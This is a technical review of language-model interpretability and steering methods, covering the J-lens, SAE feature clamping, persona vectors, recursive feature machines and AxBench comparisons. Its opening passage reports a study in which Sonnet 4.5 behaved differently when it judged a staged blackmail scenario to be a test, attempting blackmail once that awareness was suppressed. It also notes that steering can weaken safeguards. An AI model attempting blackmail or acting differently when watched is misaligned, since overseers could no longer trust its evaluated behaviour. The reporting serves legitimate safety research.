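In another experiment, the researchers deleted only directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" while Sonnet 4.5 responded to a staged opportunity for blackmail. The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Neel Nanda points out that the deletion may mostly have stopped the model from writing those words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

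Training can change the J-space too. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked for them. Its average dishonesty score on a separate test without interruptions fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" became more active in the lens. Deleting the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and a similar deletion raised it to 0.23, undoing a little over half of the improvement.

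### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can name a concept only if a single token does. For "blackmail" it gives "black", and for "photosynthesis" it gives "phot". As a partial remedy, Gurnee and colleagues collected passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words and computed

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_word − μ)

where μ_word is the average activation just before the word, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance of the activations. This is the Fisher discriminant with λ added, so here too the method relies on labelled examples. With these vectors, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the method sometimes skips to the answer and misses the steps before it.

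A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts fit together, so "dog", "bites" and "man" could mean that a dog bites a man or that a man bites a dog. Some readings make no sense. Nobody knows how a concept gets into the J-space. The early layers appear nearly empty, which could reflect how the model works or a failure of the lens.

### Replications on open models

Nanda and two students tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, computing the lens from 25 passages. Anthropic collected their results with several invited reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The tests on multilingual prompts and typing errors replicated. Swapping concepts before the model named them had a weak effect in the expected direction. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks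 could be due to experimenter error or a less capable model.

The two-step questions matter most. On Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris had closely related directions. If so, the model might find "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them together, without first identifying the country. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. I think the Qwen results support only the weaker conclusion that the lens finds meaningful concepts in another model. They leave open whether that model uses those concepts as steps in its reasoning.

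*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence against the method because the author describes themselves as a beginner, the models are small and old, and the main test was predicting the next token, where the original paper also found that the J-lens does worst. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose, but the author didn't test whether it finds hidden intermediate concepts. Readers can try examples that involve such concepts on open models through Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page, which includes the spider question on a Qwen model.

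Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They also note that, unlike the brain's workspace, the J-space consists of directions shared among ordinary neurons instead of a dedicated group of cells, and has almost none of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought in mind. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Using the lens to find concepts depends little on whether the workspace comparison holds.

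### Choosing between a graph and a lens

For the Dallas question, an attribution graph shows a proposed route from the city to the state to the capital, and how much each step contributes. The J-lens might list "Texas" in the middle layers and "Austin" later, but it wouldn't show what produced "Texas" or how the model got from "Texas" to "Austin". A graph can also include features that have no convenient name, such as those that track the length of a line, while the J-lens leaves out most of the activation.

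The lens needs only one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once and can then apply to any prompt. Cross-layer transcoders take far more computing power to train, and someone has to interpret each graph. For a long conversation, it makes sense to use the lens to find the few positions where something interesting happens, and to build graphs for those. A position where a well-practised behaviour might be at work may still be worth graphing even if the lens shows nothing there, because the Spanish passages and line breaks show that such behaviour can bypass the J-space.

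## How a concept is turned up or down, and what demonstrations show

Researchers usually turn a concept up or down by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation, removing the activation's component along that direction, or holding an SAE feature at a chosen strength.

### Adding a direction

Adding is the simplest operation:

h′ = h + αv

A positive steering strength α turns the concept up, and a negative one turns it down. Researchers differ on which layers to change. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compute a separate vector for each layer and add it at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B they steer 31 of the 32 layers, leaving out the first because including it makes the strength hard to tune.

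They also looked for the layers that matter most by giving the model an instruction that mentions the concept and measuring the attention from later tokens to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this attention was generally highest in layers 5 to 20 and close to zero at both ends of the network. But steering all the layers worked best in a test with 25 concepts. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, though steering half of them worked about as well.

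### Projecting a direction out

To remove a concept, researchers can subtract whatever component the activation has along its direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here v has length 1. Projecting v out always makes the reading along v zero, whereas subtracting a fixed multiple of v lowers every reading by the same amount. In the earlier example, a French text had a reading of 2.6 and another text had −0.2. Subtracting 2.6v changes these to 0 and −2.8, which is unusually negative. Projecting v out changes both to 0. Researchers often project v out at every layer and token, because a later layer could otherwise add the concept back to the residual stream.

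A reading of zero isn't always neutral. If French texts average 8 along v and English texts average 5, a reading of 0 may be lower than that of any ordinary text. In that case, h′ = h − (h · v − 5)v makes more sense, because it sets every reading to the English average.

### Holding a feature at a set value

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe how to hold, or *clamp*, an SAE feature:

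1. Encode the activation x to get the feature strengths, decode them to get the reconstruction x̂, and save the error e = x − x̂.
2. Replace the strength of feature i with a chosen value α, leaving the other strengths as they are.
3. Decode the new strengths and add e back.

The other features, the decoder's offset and the error all cancel, which leaves

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's original strength and dᵢ is its direction. Clamping is therefore the same as adding the feature's direction, with a steering strength that allows for how active the feature already is. With α = 400, it adds 400dᵢ where the feature is inactive and 370dᵢ where its strength is 30. With α = 0, it removes the feature's contribution. The J-space swaps described earlier work similarly, except that they give two directions each other's strengths.

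Adding the error back preserves the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries that explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so using the reconstruction alone could have removed up to about a third of that variance.

Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features at layer 17 or 32 of Gemma 2 9B, on every token, including the one that marks the start of the text. They expected different features to need different strengths, so they tried 20 values between 100 and 575 for each feature.

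### How strength relates to the activation's length

A steering strength, like the length of a concept vector, means little unless compared with the model's activations. Davarmanesh and colleagues typically use strengths between −1 and 1. With the standard deviation given earlier, about 0.1 per entry, a typical activation in Llama-3.1-8B lies about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 from the average. Adding a vector of length 1 at one layer moves the activation by about a sixth of that distance. In Gemma-3-12B, the corresponding distance is roughly 4,000 to 5,000, so the same vector would have almost no effect.

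Steering vectors added at several layers also accumulate, because the residual stream is a sum. If the vectors at 31 layers all had length 1 and pointed the same way, a strength of 0.5 at each layer would add a vector of length 15.5 in total. The total is smaller if the directions differ between layers.

A more comparable measure is the ratio r = α/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the activation's length and v has length 1. If v is at right angles to h, adding αv turns the activation by an angle of arctan(r) and makes it √(1 + r²) times as long:

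| Ratio r | Angle turned | Length compared with original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 |
| 10 | 84° | 10.05 |

Each later layer rescales the activation before using it, so the angle largely determines what that layer computes. But the length still matters, because if the activation becomes ten times as long, a later layer's usual contribution makes up only a tenth as much of the total, and the added vector outweighs much of the model's other computation.

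Steering can also turn the activation without making it longer. *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* compares this with ordinary addition at nearly the same angles. Turning alone steered better at low strengths but consistently did worse on tests of text quality, and the damage was much greater at high strengths. Ordinary addition also quickly makes text incoherent at high strengths, as *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports.

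### Side effects from overlap alone

Adding αv changes the reading along any other direction w by α(v · w). Two concepts can therefore affect each other even if the later layers treat them separately.

Take the three directions of length 1 from the earlier dictionary example, which lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Their dot products are all −½, so adding d₁ at strength 1 raises the reading along d₁ by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5 each. Suppose the activation is d₂ to begin with:

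| Activation | Reading along d₁ | Reading along d₂ | Reading along d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₂ | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| d₂ + d₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| d₂ + 2d₁ | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

At strength 1, the reading for the concept that was already present falls by half. At strength 2, it disappears. A better steering vector wouldn't help, because the three directions sum to zero. The three readings must therefore sum to zero too, so one can't rise unless another falls.

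Projecting out an absent concept can also do damage. The activation d₂ has a reading of −0.5 along d₁, so projecting out d₁ adds 0.5d₁ and lowers the reading along d₂ from 1 to 0.75. Clamping the first feature to zero would leave the activation unchanged, because the SAE in that example already gives the feature a strength of zero.

Most directions in a large model overlap far less than these, but a high steering strength magnifies small overlaps. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.05, steering along one at strength 400 changes the reading along the other by 20. Directions for related concepts tend to overlap more. Anthropic found features for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square near the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, so turning up the bridge feature probably turns up features for other San Francisco landmarks too. How much this affects the output depends on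 how the later layers use those readings.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and other features

In the best-known steering demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. In the largest SAE, which had 34 million features, they found one feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge and to the first sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When they clamped the feature to 10 times its highest observed strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

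Anthropic then let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's replies kept returning to the bridge. The demonstration lasted 24 hours, according to dlouapre's *Eiffel Tower Llama*. In that project, dlouapre tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct keep returning to the Eiffel Tower in the same way, and found this harder than it looked.

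Features for computer code gave more precise results. One feature was active on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and on errors such as dividing by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues changed its strength in two opposite ways:

- They gave the model a correct function for adding two numbers and clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum. The model produced an error message instead of the answer.
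- They introduced a misspelling into the function and clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum. The model gave the answer, 3, that the function would have produced without the mistake. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the function correctly, though this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, even when they did it by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature to 5 times its maximum activation and asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

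These results show that changing the features causes specific changes in the output. The researchers labeled each feature using text where it was active, then tested the label on text where it was inactive, so the tests checked new predictions. The addition example is particularly convincing because a large but arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce both the right sum and a matching explanation.

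Demonstrations are weaker evidence about what the features normally do. No ordinary text activates a feature at 10 times its maximum, and an SAE feature's strength is never negative in normal use. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the bridge label fits the feature only at very high strengths. In Anthropic's own automated ratings, the label was irrelevant to a typical text where the feature is active. Clamping the feature far above its maximum can't establish what it does in those texts.

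A few chosen examples also can't show how often steering works. Templeton and colleagues picked features with clear interpretations from among millions, and they usually showed one prompt for each effect. To measure the failure rate, they would have had to choose features and prompts without knowing which would work. They would also have needed to test what else steering changed, and whether asking the model to pretend to be a bridge would work as well.

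### Persona vectors

In 2025, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* made it possible to start from a description of a character trait instead of searching through a dictionary. Its automated procedure takes the trait's name and a short description, and generates prompts that lead the model to show the trait or its opposite. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of responses.

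The researchers concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism, according to their LessWrong post, also titled *Persona vectors*. Adding the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* gives the example of a made-up recipe for Martian soup.

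These results show that at least part of each vector causes its trait. Each vector is a difference of means, so it may also reflect other differences between the two sets of responses.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting a persona vector can suppress a trait that a model picked up in fine-tuning. It also describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, and combined them to control several traits at once.

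Anthropic also tried adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning to prevent the model from learning that trait. This can work because the vector supplies part of the shift that the weights would otherwise learn. For example, if the training data rewards a shift of 5 along the evil direction and the researchers add a shift of 3, the weights only need to learn the remaining 2. When the researchers stop adding the vector after training, the model has a shift of 2 instead of 5. Unlike ordinary steering, this method affects the weights.

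The researchers report that the method caused little or no loss of general ability, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A reader disputed this in the online discussion *Persona vectors Anthropic paper*, saying that a strength of 1.0 reduced the evil score from about 90% to about 50% but also lowered the MMLU score. If those figures are right, the method reduces the trait substantially but far from completely, with some loss of general ability.

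### Recursive feature machines

A study by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin, published in *Science* in February 2026, tested steering on many more concepts. Its preprint is *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025). The team found directions with a *recursive feature machine* (RFM), a method that some of them had introduced in 2024. For one concept at one layer, it works roughly as follows:

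1. Collect activations from prompts with the concept, labelled 1, and prompts without it, labelled 0.
2. Fit a function g that predicts an activation's label from its distances to the labelled examples.
3. Compute the gradient of g at each example, and combine the gradients into the matrix M = (1/n) Σ ∇g(hᵢ)∇g(hᵢ)ᵀ, where n is the number of examples.
4. Fit g again, now using M to give more weight to distances along directions that affected the prediction. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
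5. Take the top eigenvector of M as the concept direction.

For any direction v of length 1, vᵀMv is the average squared rate at which the prediction changes along v. The top eigenvector of M is the direction that makes this average largest. If the gradients at two examples are (3, 1) and (3, −1), M has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (1, 0). The opposite vector, (−1, 0), is also a top eigenvector, so researchers have to check which of the two strengthens the concept.

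If g were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the RFM would return the same direction as an ordinary linear probe. The extra steps matter only when the relationship between activations and labels is nonlinear. Even then, the result is a single direction, which the team added in the usual way to steer the model.

### The 512-concept study

The study covered 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples:

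- fears, such as of marriage, insects or buttons
- experts, such as a medievalist or a social influencer
- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused
- fondness for a place, such as Boston or Kuala Lumpur
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace or Neil deGrasse Tyson

To find the direction for a fear of marriage, the researchers asked the model for its thoughts on general statements such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an instruction to play someone afraid of marriage. Finding a direction took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. In one demonstration, the team strengthened a "conspiracy theorist" direction in a model that handles images and text, and the model then answered a question about the "Blue Marble"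 photograph of the Earth like a conspiracy theorist.

The directions transferred well between languages, and the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. This suggests that a direction captures more than a set of English words. The team could combine directions to steer towards several concepts at once. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, as UC San Diego acknowledges.

MIT News says the team could steer more than 500 concepts. But when Davarmanesh and colleagues, who include one of the original team, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with the study's method, they succeeded with only 49.3% of the concepts. GPT-4o judges the steered answers to five questions per concept, and each concept gets its best score over the strengths tried. The figure is somewhat generous, since a user would have to find the right strength first.

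They traced much of the failure to a small detail. Every prompt ends with the same few tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply. The study took its activations from the token that closes this marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried the token that opens it, and a method that chooses a token at each layer by how much attention it pays to the instruction:

| Concept class | Closing token (original choice) | Opening token | Chosen by attention |
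|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
| Places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% |

Also replacing the label 1 with the amount of the model's attention to the instruction raised success above 90%. This accounts for an instruction affecting some answers more than others. An instruction to fear snakes, for example, affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than the answer to "What color is the sky?". A failed steering attempt is weak evidence that a model has no usable direction for a concept, because a slightly different way of finding the direction may work.

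The same sensitivity complicates the study's finding that newer and larger models were more steerable. If the original choice of token suited the larger models better, they would look more steerable even if the smaller ones had equally good directions. The finding also covers only models with public weights, because the team couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

Steering may also not have been necessary in this study. The examples with the concept come from prompts that explicitly tell the model to act it out, so the resulting direction captures part of what the instruction does to the activations. An alternative is to leave the instruction in the prompt. The preprint reports that steering can improve a model's abilities beyond standard prompting, but a high success rate on the 512 concepts doesn't establish that steering works better than prompting for fears, moods or personas.

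## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) directly compared steered, prompted and fine-tuned models by having them express each of hundreds of concepts while answering the same questions. Prompting easily outperformed the other methods, and SAE features did badly. Later papers argue that the test underestimated SAEs, and they have narrowed the gap between SAEs and prompting on this benchmark but not closed it.

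### The AxBench comparison

AxBench uses the assistant versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels that Neuronpedia lists for Gemma Scope features. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contain each concept, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma models served as negative examples. The main methods were:

- *Prompting.* A language model writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept, and this goes before the user's instruction.
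- *Fine-tuning.* Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA trains a small addition to them. LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues also class as fine-tuning, trains a small edit to the activations.
- *Adding a direction.* The direction is a difference of means, a linear probe's vector, or the decoder column of the SAE feature whose label supplied the concept.
- *ReFT-r1*, their own method. It also adds one direction per concept, but trains it so that the model becomes more likely to produce the example responses and so that readings along it detect the concept.

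Each method answers ten everyday instructions per concept. Methods that add a direction try 14 strengths. Five instructions determine the best strength for each concept, and the other five provide the score. A language model judges each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

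The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French with an "alcohol" feature turned up, but then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the overall score was 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave that answer 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

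The table shows steering scores averaged over all four layers, the scores for the two layers of the larger model, and the results of a separate test of detecting concepts in text. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Steering, all layers | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 | Detection |
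|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
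| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, which a response gets by scoring one on all three counts. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the responses steered with SAE features scored zero. By similar reasoning, at least 45% of the prompted responses scored above zero on all three counts.

ReFT-r1 did much better than the other added directions, and on one layer of the smaller model it matched LoRA. Adding a single direction can therefore work fairly well, and the difference of means and the SAE features scored low at least partly because of the choice of direction.

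How well a method detected a concept was a poor guide to how well it steered towards it. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

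Every concept on the list comes from a feature in the SAE's dictionary, which helps the SAE because it never has to steer towards a concept it lacks. But the features' automatic labels are often wrong, and this lowers its scores. If a feature for "can't" is labelled as negative contractions, as in the earlier example, the difference of means would still learn from negative contractions in general, while the SAE would steer towards "can't" alone and score lower for missing the rest. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE's poor scores partly reflect the labels, which also tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

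### Choosing features by their effect on the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the problem is picking features by the texts that activate them. They apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder column to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes, then compute two scores.

The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list. The *output score* measures whether strengthening the feature makes the listed tokens more likely. Arad and colleagues run the model on the words "In my experience," with the feature turned up very high, and compute

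output score = P(steered) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

In this formula, p is the probability of the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions, r is that token's rank, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the factor in brackets is 0.996 even for a token ranked 1,000th, so in practice the score is close to the increase in p. Computing the score takes about one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples.

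One feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

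Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few scored high on both, and even some of those steered oddly. A feature for "contact", for example, filled the text with "lenses". This suggests that a label based on activating texts often describes what a feature detects but not what it does when strengthened.

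In their first steering test, features with high output scores put the listed tokens into the text about twice as often as the average feature. This is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether those tokens become more likely. Their second test is better evidence because it uses AxBench's concepts and judging method:

| Features used | 9B layer 20 | 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
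| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came from rerunning the test before any filtering. At layer 31, the rerun multiplied the score by 2.8 and the strictest filter multiplied it by another 1.2. At layer 20, those factors were 1.5 and 1.9. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because it used different instructions or because the judge is unstable. If so, rerunning the other methods might also have raised their scores, which Arad and colleagues copied from the original paper. That makes it hard to say whether filtered SAE features, which scored 0.470 at layer 31, really beat ReFT-r1, which scored 0.401.

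Filtering also changes the set of concepts. If four concepts score 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, the average is 0.3. Dropping the last three raises the average to 1, but steering towards the dropped concepts hasn't improved. A fair comparison would score prompting and fine-tuning on the same remaining concepts. The output score is still useful for identifying in advance which features probably won't work.

### Labelling features from people's tags

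Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, their procedure goes as follows:

1. Measure the share of tokens in each post on which the feature is active, and predict the tag wherever this share exceeds a threshold.
2. Compare the predictions with the real tags using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They adjust it so that common and rare tags are comparable, and so that false alarms count heavily.
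3. Discard tags with too few posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best feature–tag pairs for each forum.

They then steered Gemma 2 9B with each pair and scored the results as in AxBench. On several forums, steering with the features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting with the same tags still did better overall, though the two had similar concept scores. Steering therefore scored lower mainly because it made the answers less fluent or less relevant.

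The comparison between prompting and steering is sound because both used the same labels and instructions. The comparison with LoRA is much weaker, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting did better with the simple tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, and LoRA might also have done better with the simple tags.

#### The effect of keeping the best pairs

Keeping only the best pairs can explain a large difference in scores between tests of the same dictionary. Suppose 50 of 500 features steer with an average score of 0.6 and the other 450 average 0.12. The average over all 500 is then (50 × 0.6 + 450 × 0.12)/500 ≈ 0.17, about what Wu and colleagues found, while the best 50 score about the same as LoRA. Both results could be right, because a test of random features measures how well steering works for a typical label, whereas selecting features shows that some parts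 of the dictionary can steer well.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose the pairs without looking at their steering scores, because selecting on those scores would have made the result nearly worthless. They did use steering results to tune the procedure's settings, but only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums. The procedure also worked at layer 17 and on the other four forums, which served as a check. In a control experiment, 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, which suggests that the choice of features and labels explains most of the improvement.

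The result is less helpful to someone who starts with a particular concept, because a high average for other concepts doesn't help if none of the selected features matches theirs. The procedure also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with the Llama Scope dictionaries.

#### The effect of tuning the strength

Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature. They say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write in the AxBench paper that they chose the strength independently for every concept. Separate strengths therefore probably don't explain the different results.

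A more likely difference is how much data each study used to choose a strength. AxBench chose between 14 strengths using five responses each. If a strength gives a non-zero score 20% of the time, all five responses score zero in 33% of cases (0.8⁵), and a good strength then looks no better than a useless one. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 responses at each strength and repeatedly split them, using 15 to choose a strength and the other five to score it. With 15 responses, the chance of seeing only zeros falls to 3.5%. Both studies scored the chosen strength on responses that hadn't influenced the choice, which prevents lucky results from inflating the score. Anyone who steers with a new feature also has to search for a strength, which prompting doesn't require.

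Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. Arad and colleagues' filter also added little at layer 31, next to one of the two layers that Jørgensen and Hansen used, so this result may not contradict theirs. The output score may matter less when labels are precise, since precise labels already exclude many of the features that would fail.

The judge also made mistakes. It gave a concept score of 0 to a response in which a "Spain" feature had made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and to one in which a "training" feature had filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy". In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than the judge on some criteria, but there was no clear bias towards one method.

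### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better in general, as one might expect if clear labels help with steering. It compares 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five kinds of SAE and six levels of sparsity. It measures interpretability with automated label scores and steering with AxBench's scores, averaging over a sample of features for each SAE.

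They then took every pair of dictionaries and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs where it did minus the share where it did not (with a correction for ties), was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Interpretability therefore predicts steering performance, but only weakly. The study compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the most interpretable features within one dictionary are the best to steer with.

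#### Selecting by change in confidence

Wang and colleagues also proposed another way to choose features. They strengthen a feature and measure how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes:

ΔC = −ln p_steered + ln p_normal

If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is −1.1. Features that produce a large change in C, in either direction, are favoured. ΔC does not depend on the concept, so it can only identify features that have a strong effect of some kind.

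| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper's main reported result is a 52.52% improvement over the output score. This figure is the difference between two percentage gains, both measured from the scores with no selection. Measured from the output-score results, the gain averages about 30%, and some of it may come from trying several groups of features for each dictionary and keeping the best. All of these scores are far below what prompting achieved in AxBench.

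Among the features selected this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This may be because interpretability mostly helps to avoid features that do nothing, and offers no further advantage once those are removed.

#### The two results on sparsity

Wang and colleagues found that the link between interpretability and steering was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. Jørgensen and Hansen found that dictionaries with an L0 of about 10 steered no better than denser ones, which they contrast with Wang and colleagues' result.

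The two findings are compatible because one concerns the correlation between interpretability and steering scores, and the other concerns the average steering score. Suppose three sparse dictionaries have interpretability scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and steering scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three dense ones have the same interpretability scores but steering scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The correlation is 1 for the sparse group and −0.33 for the dense group, but both groups have an average steering score of 0.2. The trend is also uncertain, since each sparsity level has only 15 dictionaries and only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. For now there is little reason to choose a very sparse dictionary just for steering.

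### Combining features with other methods

Some researchers combine labelled examples with a dictionary, so that the dictionary can help remove confounds from a difference of means. *Feature Guided Activation Additions*, a method by Soo and colleagues, starts from such a difference and optimises over SAE features to build the steering vector. Others have used SAEs to remove irrelevant meanings from an existing vector.

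*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) addresses feature splitting, which can spread one concept over several features. Researchers usually pick the few features whose activity correlates most strongly with the behaviour they want, but the paper finds that this isn't the best way to choose features for steering. Features whose directions are similar to a probe's vector tend to steer about equally well, so adding the neighbours of the top features can recover parts of the concept that the usual method misses.

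In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) present a different hybrid that steers attention *queries*, the vectors that determine which earlier positions a token attends to. They train a small SAE for each attention head in one layer and average the feature strengths over examples of each kind of output. To steer, they move the strengths step by step toward the target's average and away from the other averages. The edit therefore depends on the current text, unlike an ordinary steering vector, which is fixed.

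They tested this on small maps drawn in text. The model had to find a short, safe or long path, and a program could check the answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Short | Safe | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 29.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Difference of means in the residual stream | 53.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Optimised queries, no SAE | 54.0% | 14.8% | 7.8% |
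| Optimised queries with SAE | 55.5% | 15.2% | 8.4% |

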